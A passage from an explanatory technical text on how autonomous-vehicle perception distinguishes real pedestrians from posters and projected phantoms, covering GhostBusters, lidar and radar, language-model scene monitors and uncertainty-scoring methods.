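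These were demonstrations, so they do not show how often ordinary advertisements have this effect. The Tesla tests took place on closed roads, and the "billboard" was a television standing in the road, much nearer the car's path than most advertising. The 4 mph slowdown was also far milder than the emergency stop for the bus advertisement. The hardware and software are now at least six years old.

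Nassi and colleagues attribute phantoms to training that never taught the detectors to distinguish real objects from fake ones, not to programming bugs.

That does not explain why the radar and ultrasonic sensors failed to prevent the braking. The group suspects a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an object that only the camera has detected. This is a guess about Tesla's software, but the policy is reasonable if the other sensors sometimes miss real people. Suppose the camera leaves a 50% chance that a figure is real and the radar returns no echo. If radar misses one real pedestrian in five and never returns an echo from a projection, the chance that the figure is real falls only to about 17%. That is still above the 0.1% braking threshold from the earlier example, so the car should brake. It could justifiably drive on only if radar missed fewer than about one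 real pedestrian in 1,000.

### Signs that a figure is a picture

A moving camera can measure depth. As the car approaches, nearby points spread across the image faster than distant ones, so a person standing in front of a panel on a bus shifts against it, while a figure printed on the panel does not. But the shift can be tiny. With a camera like the one used for EuroCity, a person standing one metre in front of the panel and two metres to the side of the camera's line of travel shifts by about 3.5 pixels against the panel as the car approaches from 40 metres to 20. If they lean back so that their chest is only 20 centimetres in front of the panel, the shift is about 0.7 pixels, which is easily lost in noise.

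Surface texture and lighting are most useful for telling projections from real objects. An image projected onto bricks or leaves picks up their texture, and at night it is brighter than a real object in the same place. A good print on a smooth bus panel in daylight shows neither sign, although its shading may not match the direction of the sun.

Movement is stronger evidence of a real person than stillness is of a picture, because a printed figure never moves, but a person waiting for a bus may also stand still for several seconds. Movement is weaker evidence when the figure is on a video screen, where a pictured person can walk, turn and wave.

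A figure's position can also reveal that it is not a real person, but a small gap beneath the feet, like the printed actor's, is weak evidence because real people stand on kerbs and steps.

Human drivers also know what advertisements are, so they can recognise a figure as a picture from a film title beside it, a printed border or the same actor repeated along a bus, without measuring depth. Training a detector to put boxes around people does not specifically require it to learn these cues.

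### Four small networks and a combined verdict

Nassi and colleagues built a countermeasure called GhostBusters that uses only the camera. It checks an object after a detector has found it. They developed it for road signs, and four small neural networks each receive a different part of the evidence:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
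- The surface network receives the cropped sign in full colour and looks for unrealistic textures, such as brick.
- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame.

A fifth network combines the internal features of these four and classifies the sign as real or phantom. Separating the evidence prevents the system from relying on one easy cue. For example, a single network trained on signs at night could learn only that phantoms are bright.

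The group tested GhostBusters on 5,108 images. Its area under the curve was above 0.99, so it ranked a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real sign more than 99% of the time. At a threshold that rejected no real signs, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. When GhostBusters checked the output of seven road-sign detectors, the share of phantoms that fooled them fell from around 90% to below 1% on average.

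The group chose the threshold to produce a false-alarm rate of zero, so that rate may not hold on new images. Even a fresh test on 5,108 real signs with no mistakes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system rejects fewer than about one real sign in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passed 500 signs a day could reject about two real ones a week. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in new cities or on new kinds of display.

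At least one of the four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of the samples. The group considers this a strength, since combining networks helps only if they make different mistakes. But disagreement alone would be a poor warning sign, because it would occur for nearly every object. When the group attacked the combined system with eight image manipulation methods, it was much harder to deceive than any single network. It was also fast, taking 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

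GhostBusters would need new training and testing to distinguish real people from pictures of them. The phantoms in its data were projections on nine surfaces, and the real signs were filmed at night, so its light network would get little useful information from a daytime poster. Context would also be less informative, because a road sign normally stands on a pole while a pedestrian can be almost anywhere, including beside a bus. Depth should help more than it does with signs, because a real person, unlike a real sign, is not flat like a picture.

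### What lidar and radar contribute

Developers have long used such pictures to explain why a car needs several types of sensor. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes camera software that mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones. Waymo makes the same point with the stop sign from the first section, but does not mention pictured people. It says only that lidar helps the software reason about the sign, without specifying how much evidence the car needs before it ignores something the camera has detected.

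How much lidar helps depends on how many laser points land on the figure. Suppose a sensor takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees, both horizontally and vertically. At 40 metres the points are 14 centimetres apart, so about 45 land on an adult, enough to distinguish a rounded body from a flat panel. At 150 metres only about three do. Waymo says its lidar can capture an object's size and distance up to 300 metres away, but measuring an object's distance takes fewer points than measuring its shape.

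Radar measures speed, so it can confirm that a figure is walking, or that a "pedestrian" on the side of a bus is moving at exactly the speed of the bus. It is less useful when the bus has stopped beside a waiting person, because neither that person nor an actor printed on the bus is moving. The metal side of the bus also returns a strong echo, which can hide the weaker echo from a person standing close to it.

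Even perfect depth measurements would not always determine what a car should do, because flat objects can be solid and real people can be close to them.

| Object | What lidar measures | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected on the road | The road surface | Drive on |
| Actor printed on a bus | A flat panel | Avoid the bus and ignore the figure |
| Cardboard cut-out in the lane | A flat shape with a gap behind its edges | Avoid it |
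| Person leaning against a poster | A slight bulge on a flat panel | Allow for the person stepping out |
| Wall painted to look like open road | A flat surface across the lane | Stop |

Two simple rules fail on the cardboard cut-out. A rule that accepts any figure with depth edges would classify it as a person, and a rule that rejects any flat figure would dismiss it even though it is standing in the road. Dismissing it is the worse mistake, because the car has to avoid the cardboard anyway and someone may be holding it.

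A wall painted to look like a road creates the opposite problem to a pictured pedestrian, because the picture hides a real obstacle. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) reports on a video in which Mark Rober, who makes popular science videos, tested a Tesla against such a wall. The car, using an older version of Autopilot, drove through it. One informal test is weak evidence about current software, but it shows why software that recognizes a picture must still establish what is behind it or what it is printed on before continuing to drive.

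A person standing in front of a poster is the most dangerous case. If the real person and the one on the poster overlap in the camera image, the detector may keep only the box around the pictured one. A check that finds a flat panel behind most of that box could then dismiss both. It would be safer to remove only the measurements that lie on the panel and check whether any remain in front of it. This still requires enough laser points on the real person, and distant people receive fewer, so the car should be slower to dismiss figures that are far away.

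### A language model as a judge of context

Depth measurements can show that a stop sign is part of a large flat panel, but a person knows immediately that a sign printed on a billboard does not apply to traffic. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can supply this knowledge. It defines a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of familiar objects that could mislead a robot, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights.

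Their monitor worked in three steps, twice a second:

1. A detector called OWL-ViT, which searches an image for objects described in words, produced a list such as "a car on the road" or "an image of a stop sign on a billboard".
2. Software inserted the list into a prompt with worked examples. These asked, for each object, whether it was common, whether it could influence the car and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
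3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered the questions and classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

The group ran it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simple automated driver that stopped for any stop sign it detected. Every misleading scene made this driver stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway. The monitor raised an alert but did not control the car.

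| Scene | Anomalies detected | False alarms, per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% of 16 | 14% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 84% of 19 | 20% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant | 100% of 15 | 7% |
| Ordinary stop signs | – | 9% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | – | 46% |

The scoring method inflates the detection rates in the first column. A single alert while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection, whereas the group counted false alarms separately for each observation. If a billboard stays in view for five seconds, the monitor examines it ten times. A monitor that raised alerts at random on 14% of observations would catch about 78% of such billboards. The 94% detection rate is better than that, but by much less than it first appears. The 46% false alarm rate near ordinary traffic lights is also a serious practical problem, because at two observations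 a second it means nearly one false alarm every second.

Many of the errors came from the descriptions. OWL-ViT sometimes reported billboards that weren't there, and in one image it described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. A car that relied on this description could fail to stop at the junction. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the detector's output with correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor found every anomaly, and false alarms at ordinary traffic lights fell from 46% to 15%.

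The remaining errors came from the language model. It once classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because an autonomous vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". In another scene it raised an alarm about a building beside the road. Changing the order of the objects in either description reversed the verdict, so the model's answer depended partly on an order that had no bearing on the road.

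The monitor was also a poor check on the detector that the driving software used. In ordinary scenes it caught only 9% of that detector's mistakes, while a numerical uncertainty score caught 80% with a similar rate of false alarms. The monitor did better than the score on the billboards, of which the score flagged only 13%. A detector that correctly recognises the shape of a stop sign is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

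The text descriptions also bring back the problem of a fixed list. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used OWL-ViT in a similar way, and its vocabulary included the phrase "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs", a case someone had to think of in advance. The list can be much longer than a normal detector's list of classes, but an object missing from it may never reach the language model.

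### Models that examine the image directly

Vision-language models need no such list, but they are not necessarily better at noticing misleading pictures. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) simulated scenes of the same kinds and scored each frame separately. They compared it with a system that divides the image into objects, computes an embedding for each object and measures its distance from the embeddings in a database of scenes the car can handle.

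| Scene | GPT-4o: detected / false alarms | Embeddings: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% / 3% | 17% / 11% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% / 6% | 54% / 17% |
| Strange object | 62% / 8% | 37% / 18% |

GPT-4o's 12% is not comparable with the earlier monitor's 94%, because the first is a share of frames and the second a share of whole encounters. Still, GPT-4o classified most frames with a stop sign on a billboard as normal. Ronecker and colleagues suggest that the prompt may not have defined the problem well enough and that simulated images may have confused the model. The embeddings did little better on billboards, flagging 17% of the anomalous frames and 11% of the normal ones. They respond mainly to novelty, and neither stop signs nor billboards are novel.

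Real photographs and more structured questions produced much better results. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, evaluated 33 vision-language models on images of real roads. They had the models describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately, and then judge the whole scene. This raised the share of anomalies found by about 18.5 percentage points compared with simply asking whether the scene was anomalous. They then trained a small open model on images labelled this way. With a single question per image, it found 90.8% of anomalies and had an overall accuracy of 93.8%.

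Half of the test images contained an anomaly, so these figures imply false alarms on about 3% of normal images. Anomalies are far rarer on real roads, and if one image in 1,000 contained one, about 97% of the model's alarms would be false. Many of the dataset's anomalies are unlike posters, so the overall figure, like an average calibration error, could obscure poor results on pictures of people.

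*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested 25 models with questions about videos of rare driving situations, and the best reached an accuracy of only 46.52%. Models with extra training on driving data had no consistent advantage over general ones.

### Judging the car's response

A car should ignore a stop sign on a billboard but stop for a fire hose lying across its lane. Both are anomalies, so detecting an anomaly is not enough to decide whether to brake. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore used a vision-language model to choose what the car should do, based on a short video that ended before the car's main reaction. The options were continuing, slowing, stopping and waiting, and the prompt included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards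 from depictions. The model then received a description of the car's actual motion and applied a fixed rule to decide whether it matched the chosen action.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method judged 83.0% correctly, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the whole video in one step. It caught 77% of the inappropriate reactions instead of 54%, but wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate ones instead of 7%. The clips came from only 15 types of scene, so the result depends heavily on which types the group chose. In a variant of the test, half of the errors came from a single type, a mural painted on the road.

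With that variant, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted needlessly, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. The instruction about depictions may have contributed to the missed hazards by encouraging the model to dismiss them, though Adejumo and colleagues do not test this. If such a monitor could overrule the brakes, it would prevent many needless stops, such as those for posters, at the risk of allowing some collisions. It would be safer to let the monitor request caution but never cancel a stop, but it would then lose most of its value for posters because it could no longer prevent needless stops.

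The rule for comparing motion also misses some errors because it treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible. A car that slowed for a poster without stopping would pass, and the Tesla that slowed by 4 mph in front of the projected pedestrian probably would have too.

### Delay and invented objects

The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds to judge a clip in the same variant, running on a data-centre processor. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 650 metres in that time. In the earlier example, a car that first detected the printed actor at 80 metres had about 4.4 seconds before it had to decide on an emergency stop. GhostBusters took about a thousandth of a second, but it was trained to make only one narrow distinction.

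Response time matters even in simple driving. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had four current general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a parking lot. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway. The course did not test pictures of people, but a system judging context on the road would face the same time pressure at higher speeds.

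Invented objects are harder to assess than delay. Ronecker and colleagues warn that large models are prone to hallucination, or describing things that are not there, but their false-alarm rates do not separate invented objects from real ones that the model misjudged. The difference is important for a car because inventing a billboard around a real stop sign, as OWL-ViT did, removes a reason to stop, while inventing an elephant adds one. An overall accuracy figure counts the two errors equally.

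A model that is too slow to use while driving can still be useful beforehand. Brusnicki and colleagues used theirs to label nearly 10,000 images and trained a smaller model on those labels, which avoids querying the slow model repeatedly during driving. Results from a slow model could also be stored on a map. If one car in a fleet recorded a billboard with a life-size figure on it, a large model could take a minute to identify the figure, and the map would then mark it for later cars. Those cars would still have to check for a person standing in front of the billboard. The method would not work for digital screens that change every few seconds or for advertisements on buses, which move from street to street.

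## Uncertainty scores for objects outside the trained classes

A detector's ordinary class scores often stay high when an object belongs to none of its classes. If they fell, the detector could pick out unfamiliar objects itself, without waiting for a slow language model. In *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection*, Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an image of vegetation to six classifiers trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians. All six assigned it to one of those classes with a score close to 1. Since none of the classes fit, a score of about a third for each would have been appropriate.

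The group used networks ranging from LeNet, a small early design, to a modern vision transformer, so the problem does not come from one kind of network. Seated people, trees and poles also received very high scores.

In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on about 22,000 cars, cyclists and pedestrians cropped from KITTI, then tested it on 4,786 objects from other classes. The classifier could not label any of these objects correctly, yet its top score for them averaged 0.983, compared with 0.853 when it confused two of its trained classes. A threshold on this score would not have helped much, because an average of 0.983 means that at least 83% of the objects from other classes scored above 0.9.

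However, 94% of these objects were vans, trucks or trams, and a self-driving car that classifies a van as a "car" will usually drive sensibly. Only 45 were trees or lampposts. If the classifier had given all 45 the ideal score of a third, the average would have fallen by less than 0.01, so the average provides almost no information about vegetation. The 2023 examples are better evidence about vegetation, although they are individual images.

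### What softmax leaves out

The softmax compares the raw scores of the classes only with one another. Suppose a network with three classes produces raw scores of 3, 0 and 0 for one object, and −5, −8 and −8 for another. In both cases the first class leads the others by 3, and its share is

e³ / (e³ + e⁰ + e⁰) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁸) = 0.91

The second set of scores is the first with 8 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same number from every raw score divides every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The second object matches all three classes poorly, but the softmax still gives the first class 91% because its score exceeds the other two by the same margins as before.

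The energy score keeps the overall size of the raw scores. For raw scores z₁ to z_K, it is

E = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

A low energy means that at least one class has a large raw score. The energy is −3.09 for the first object and 4.91 for the second, and the difference is the 8 that the softmax discarded. Engineers compute the energy for a set of familiar objects, choose a threshold that most of them fall below, and flag anything above it. The calculation takes negligible time because the detector has already produced the raw scores.

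The same cancellation causes a weakness in energy scores. Ordinary softmax training adjusts the network using only the shares, so it does not directly teach the network to give unfamiliar objects small raw scores. Familiar objects often receive larger raw scores, but as a side effect. Engineers can add a training penalty that pushes the energies of familiar and unfamiliar objects apart, but this requires examples of unfamiliar objects.

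Many detectors, including those in the widely used YOLO family, avoid the softmax and calculate a separate sigmoid score for each class:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

| Raw scores | Softmax score of first class | Energy | Sigmoid score of first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | −3.09 | 0.95 |
| −5, −8, −8 | 0.91 | 4.91 | 0.007 |

Sigmoid scores do not have to add up to 1, so the detector can reject every class, as it does in the second row, or give two classes high scores at once. The softmax-based detector in the first section could reject an object only by classifying it as background.

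Sigmoid scores remove the forced choice between classes but not the overconfidence. Melotti and colleagues tested YOLOv4 on KITTI. It multiplies each sigmoid score by an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, but it still gave high scores to many false positives. A sigmoid for "pedestrian" learns to give low scores from the cars, cyclists and empty street in its training images. Its score for a printed actor depends on whether he looks more like those or like the pedestrians.

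### Correcting the scores after training

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a constant before applying the softmax. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled examples. Melotti and colleagues used 2.46 for one of their camera-based classifiers. With that constant, raw scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a top score of 0.85 instead of 0.995, but raw scores of 10, 0 and 0 still give 0.97. A poster with larger raw scores than a real but partly hidden pedestrian would therefore still score higher after the correction.

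The group's own correction replaces the softmax with a lookup in the training data. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the raw scores.
2. For each class, build a histogram of these scores, usually with 25 bars, scaled so that the heights of the bars add up to 1.
3. For a new object, find the height of the bar that its raw score falls into for each class.
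4. Add a small constant λ to each height and divide by the total over all classes.

With h_i for the height found in class i, the new score is

score_i = (h_i + λ) / Σ (h_j + λ)

The group calls this the maximum likelihood (ML) layer. If none of an object's raw scores falls within the usual range for its class, every height is zero and each of the three classes gets a score of one third. Like the energy score, the method uses the absolute size of the raw scores. A second version, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) layer, multiplies each height by the height of a bell curve fitted to the same training scores. Neither version requires retraining the network.

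| | Softmax | ML | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, untrained objects, KITTI camera images | 0.983 | 0.708 | 0.397 |
| Average score, untrained objects, KITTI lidar images | 0.970 | 0.692 | 0.394 |
| Average score, untrained objects, Lyft camera images | 0.996 | 0.454 | 0.375 |
| Average score, confusions between trained classes, KITTI camera images | 0.853 | 0.487 | 0.359 |
| F-score on trained classes, KITTI camera images | 95.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

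The F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about one point, while the scores for untrained objects fell much more. But low scores for untrained objects are useful only if real pedestrians keep higher ones, and the constant λ, which was 0.01 in these tests, lowers scores for both. For example, a real pedestrian's raw score might fall into a bar of height 0.1, which is ordinary for a histogram with 25 bars. If the other two classes have heights of zero there, the ML score is 0.11/0.13, or 0.85. If the bell curve also has a height of 0.1 there, the product of the two heights is 0.01, the same as λ, and the MAP score is 0.02/0.04, or 0.50. Part of the drop to 0.397 may therefore come from the effect of λ, regardless of whether an object is familiar.

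MAP scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. In Bayes' rule, the prior is the probability of a class before anyone has looked at the object. The software instead evaluates the "prior" at the object's own raw score, so it counts the same evidence twice.

Testing complete detections is a better way to check whether the correction separates right detections from wrong ones. Melotti and colleagues applied the correction to YOLOv4 and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the easiest group of images, MAP raised the area from 43.2% to 53.6% for cyclists and from 61.8% to 62.1% for pedestrians. The correction evidently ranks cyclists better, but for pedestrians it mostly lowered the scores without improving their order. Melotti and colleagues had also chosen λ and the number of bars by trying combinations and keeping those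 that preserved performance, which may favour the method.

The correction helped less with SECOND, a detector that uses lidar points, which already produced few high-scoring false positives. Melotti and colleagues report that its overall performance fell slightly.

### Running the network more than once

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's connections at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves this switched on after training. The software runs the same image through the network T times, with different connections missing each time, and averages the results:

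p(class) ≈ (1/T) × Σ p_t(class)

If the scores vary widely between runs, the answer depended on which connections happened to be present, which suggests that the training data did not determine it. In 2020, Feng and colleagues gave 10 to 50 runs as typical and considered this too slow for a car. For a detector that takes 38 milliseconds per image, 10 runs in sequence take about 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres, and 50 runs take 1.9 seconds, during which it travels 26 metres. In the earlier example, a car that first detected the printed actor at 40 metres had only a second and a half to decide on an emergency stop.

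Detectors can reduce this computation by rerunning only part of the network. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, added 15 dropout layers to a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector, all after the large block that extracts features from the image, so only the layers after that block have to run again.

A detector also has to match its boxes between runs before it can average them. YOLOv3 makes this easy because it divides the image into grids and ties each box to one cell, so each box refers to the same place in every run. A large image produces 120,960 such boxes. In Kraus and Dietmayer's tests, uncertainty was related to how accurately the detector placed its boxes and how much of each pedestrian was hidden. These results are useful for detecting real people, but they don't show how uncertainty behaves on objects from other classes.

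Melotti and colleagues ran seated people, trees and poles, all outside the trained classes, through a classifier 300 times each with dropout switched on, and most still received very high average scores. Temperature scaling, label smoothing (which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1) and a penalty on confident answers during training did no better. All of these results come from the same classifier design, so another might do better, but 300 runs per object is already far more than a car could run in real time.

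Feng and colleagues also describe a faster approximation called error propagation, which needs only one run. The software calculates how much variation dropout would cause in each layer and passes that estimate to the next.

### Shared doubt and disagreement

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of the separately trained copies of a network described in the first section, instead of several runs of one copy. Each copy is also trained on the images in a different order. About five networks are usually enough, according to Feng and colleagues, but computing time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five networks at 38 milliseconds each take 0.19 seconds if they run one after another. A car with enough processors can run them in parallel instead.

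An ensemble's average prediction doesn't show whether the individual networks' predictions are uncertain or confident but contradictory. The average is 50% if every network gives an object a 50% chance of being a person. It is also 50% if half the networks give 100% and the other half give 0%.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the possible answers. For two answers, it runs from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half:

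H(p) = −Σ p × log₂ p

The disagreement, also known as mutual information, is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

disagreement = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m)

Here p_m is the distribution from network m.

| Chance of a person, according to the networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half say 100%, half say 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
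| Half say 90%, half say 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All say 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

Kraus and Dietmayer give the same formula for repeated dropout runs, with each run taking the place of a network. The disagreement between runs is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and their average entropy is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

A planner that uses only the probability of a person would treat the first three rows identically, but the type of uncertainty affects what is likely to happen as the car gets closer. A blurred figure at 150 metres tends to make all the networks uncertain, and that uncertainty should shrink as the image improves. If the networks disagree about a sharp image, getting closer may not resolve the disagreement, so there is more reason to rely on another sensor.

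In the last row, all the networks are wrong together if the object is a poster. Neither column would raise an alarm.

### Measuring evidence and distance

Other methods try to get a separate measure of ignorance from one run. An evidential network does not output probabilities directly. For each of its K classes it outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more, and the software then calculates

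S = Σ (e_k + 1)

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

With three classes and no evidence for any of them, each probability is a third and the uncertainty is 1. With 9 units of evidence for every class, each probability is again a third, but S is 30 and the uncertainty is only 0.1, because there is plenty of evidence even though it conflicts. With 27 units for "pedestrian" and none for the others, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.93 and the uncertainty is also 0.1.

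This method takes no more computing time than an ordinary detector, but engineers have to change the last layer and the loss function and then retrain the network. Its main weakness is that every labelled object in the training set has a correct class, so the network learns to produce evidence for familiar objects but gets little direct training in producing none, unless engineers add other examples. It can therefore produce a lot of evidence for a strange object that shares enough features with a trained class.

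Distance methods examine the network's internal features instead of its outputs. Before deployment, engineers record the features of many training objects and calculate the mean μ and the spread σ of each feature for each class. For a new object with features f, a simple version of the distance to a class is

d = √( Σ ((f_i − μ_i) / σ_i)² )

The software flags the object if it is far from every class mean. Other versions compare the object with its nearest neighbours among the stored training objects, which takes more memory. Using class means adds little computation. With 1,000 features and eight classes, the software calculates about 8,000 differences per object, which is far less work than running the network.

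Distance scores can go wrong for objects near a class. Suppose a detector had only two features, one for a head above shoulders and one for legs, and real pedestrians averaged 10 on both with a spread of 2. An actor printed on a bus might have values of 9 and 10, which is 0.5 spreads from the average. The person in a dinosaur costume from the first section might have values of 4 and 6, which is 3.6 spreads away. Any threshold between these distances would accept the printed actor as a pedestrian while flagging the real person as outside the class.

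Real networks have hundreds of features, and some may respond to the sheen of a printed surface or the edge of a panel. But Li and colleagues found, using images of dogs, that a network need not learn a feature its training task does not require.

### Training with an "unknown" class

All of these methods use a detector trained only on its normal classes and look for signs that an object is unfamiliar to it. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) instead also trained the detector on examples of other objects. The group, from Bosch and Kiel University, started with YOLOX, a fast detector, and added a class for unknown objects to the usual eight road-user classes.

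Driving datasets contain few labelled examples for an "unknown" class, so the group took them from COCO and LVIS, two collections of everyday photographs with many more kinds of object. During training, the software combined two driving images and two from these collections into one, then blended the result with another driving image to make the two sources look more alike. Objects from the collections that belonged to a road-user class kept that class, and all other labelled objects became "unknown".

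A detector trained this way could still learn only the particular objects in those collections. To reduce this risk, the group added an occupancy score, which estimates how much of a predicted box contains objects of any kind. Its training target is

occupancy = area of the box covered by labelled objects / total area of the box

For example, a predicted box might cover parts of two parked cars, one filling 45% of the box and the other 35%. The occupancy is 0.8, but the box's intersection over union with either car is at most 0.45. Detectors often place boxes badly around objects outside their trained classes, so a measure that does not depend on good placement should find more of these objects.

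UNCOVER first keeps the boxes with a high enough ordinary score, including any it has classified as unknown. It then recovers the rejected boxes with high enough occupancy and labels them "unknown" too. It does both in a single run, and processed about 26 images per second, compared with about 3 for two methods that look for unknown objects pixel by pixel. The share of unknown objects it found ranged from about 16% in Cityscapes, where many were small and partly hidden, to 100% in a test with large, conspicuous objects. In a test with obstacles on the road, it found 82%.

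UNCOVER addresses unknown objects that detectors miss, whereas a poster of a person can be wrongly detected as a pedestrian. Schmarje and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous object is worse than giving it the wrong road-user class, because the car would probably avoid a detected object whatever its class. That is true of a crate in the lane, but the only problem with a picture of a person on a bus is the wrong class. UNCOVER's second step would not help, because it examines only boxes that the first step has rejected, and a poster that scores 0.97 for "person" has already passed the first step.

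The group's optional depth check is meant to remove "ghost" objects such as drawings and shadows. It rejects a box if the depth inside it changes steadily from bottom to top, as on a road surface, and keeps the box if the depth stays nearly constant, as on an upright object. The check would therefore remove a drawing on the road but keep a picture of an actor on the side of a bus, because the panel is upright.

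### Why a poster may not look unfamiliar

The methods differ in cost, but most of them depend on the same features.

| Method | Network runs per image | New training needed | What must be different about a poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | No | The overall size of its raw scores |
| ML and MAP layers | 1 | No | Raw scores outside the usual range |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 50, or the later layers only | Only if the network has no dropout | Its scores from run to run |
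| Deep ensemble | About 5 | Yes, for each network | Its scores from network to network |
| Evidential network | 1 | Yes | The amount of evidence |
| Feature distance | 1, plus a comparison | No | Its internal features |
| Added "unknown" class | 1 | Yes | A resemblance to the "unknown" examples |

If a network computes the same features for a printed actor and a real pedestrian, any calculation that uses only those features gives the same result for both. This applies to the energy, evidence and distance scores, and to the choice between "person" and "unknown". In the first section's example, the printed actor's raw scores were 4 for person, 2 for background, 1 for bus and 0 for the rest, which gives an energy of −4.2. If real pedestrians equally far away typically have energies between −8 and −3, the energy score would classify the actor as familiar.

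An ensemble has a better chance because its networks may learn different features. One of five might use the shadow beneath a person's feet, which a poster lacks, and disagree with the rest. But all five learned from the same images, so they could still agree on the wrong label (see the first section).

Networks that use different sensors are more likely to disagree usefully. Given a picture of an actor, a network that uses only lidar depth would receive a flat rectangle, while the camera network would receive the image of a person. Melotti and colleagues trained separate camera and lidar classifiers, and both gave objects outside the trained classes average scores of 0.97 or more. Most of those objects were vans, trucks and trams, which have the solid shape of a vehicle in lidar as well, so the result is less discouraging for flat pictures of people.

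There is little direct evidence about pictures of people. Neither study from Coimbra included posters, mannequins or statues among its untrained objects. Braun and colleagues found pictures and reflections among a detector's highest-scoring errors, but they examined only its ordinary scores. Energy or feature distance might distinguish some posters from real people where the ordinary score does not, such as prints with unusual colours or prints that show an actor only from the waist up.

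The nearest substitute for pictured people in the Coimbra data is a group of 222 seated people, whom KITTI labels separately from pedestrians. They resemble a trained class about as closely as a poster does, and the classifiers gave many of them very high scores. This supports the idea that networks do not detect objects near a trained class as unfamiliar. However, seated people are real people, and a car approaching one on the kerb would be safer with a "pedestrian" score near 1. The test treats a score of a third as ideal, so a method could improve its result by giving real people less confident scores.

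Any threshold will also flag some ordinary pedestrians. On a street with 40 people, one that accepts 95% of familiar objects would flag about two people at any moment, likely those who look least typical. A flag should therefore lead to more cautious driving or trigger another check, but should never remove a "pedestrian" box on its own.

The 2025 results from Li and colleagues on classifiers and from Montoya and colleagues on detectors, described in the first section, point to the same conclusion. The warning in *Query2Uncertainty* about corrections fitted to familiar data also applies to the histograms from Coimbra.

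### The case for collecting posters

If the detector lacks a feature that separates printed people from real ones, the direct remedy is the separate class for pictures that Braun and colleagues proposed. Training with this class encourages the network to learn such features, and the softmax can then assign probability to the new class instead of "person". In the first section's example, the printed actor had a score of 0.78 for "person". If the detector had a "picture of a person" class and gave it a raw score of 5, the score for "person" would fall to 0.25 and the new class would get 0.68.

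EuroCity's labelled posters could supply the first training examples. To help choose further images, engineers could use uncertainty to decide which ones are worth labelling, as Kraus and Dietmayer suggest. That would find posters on which the networks in an ensemble disagree, but it would miss the more troublesome ones on which they all agree. To find those, engineers could search recorded drives for "person" boxes that lie on a flat surface in the lidar data and have an annotator check them.

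The usual objection is that the list of such objects is endless, since it would also have to include mannequins, statues, scarecrows, inflatable figures outside car dealers, and things nobody has thought of. Schmarje and colleagues point out that unknown objects on real roads may be completely new, and they worry that their own "unknown" class could fit too closely to the objects it was trained on. The catch-all class that Li and colleagues tested failed because it fit its training objects too closely.

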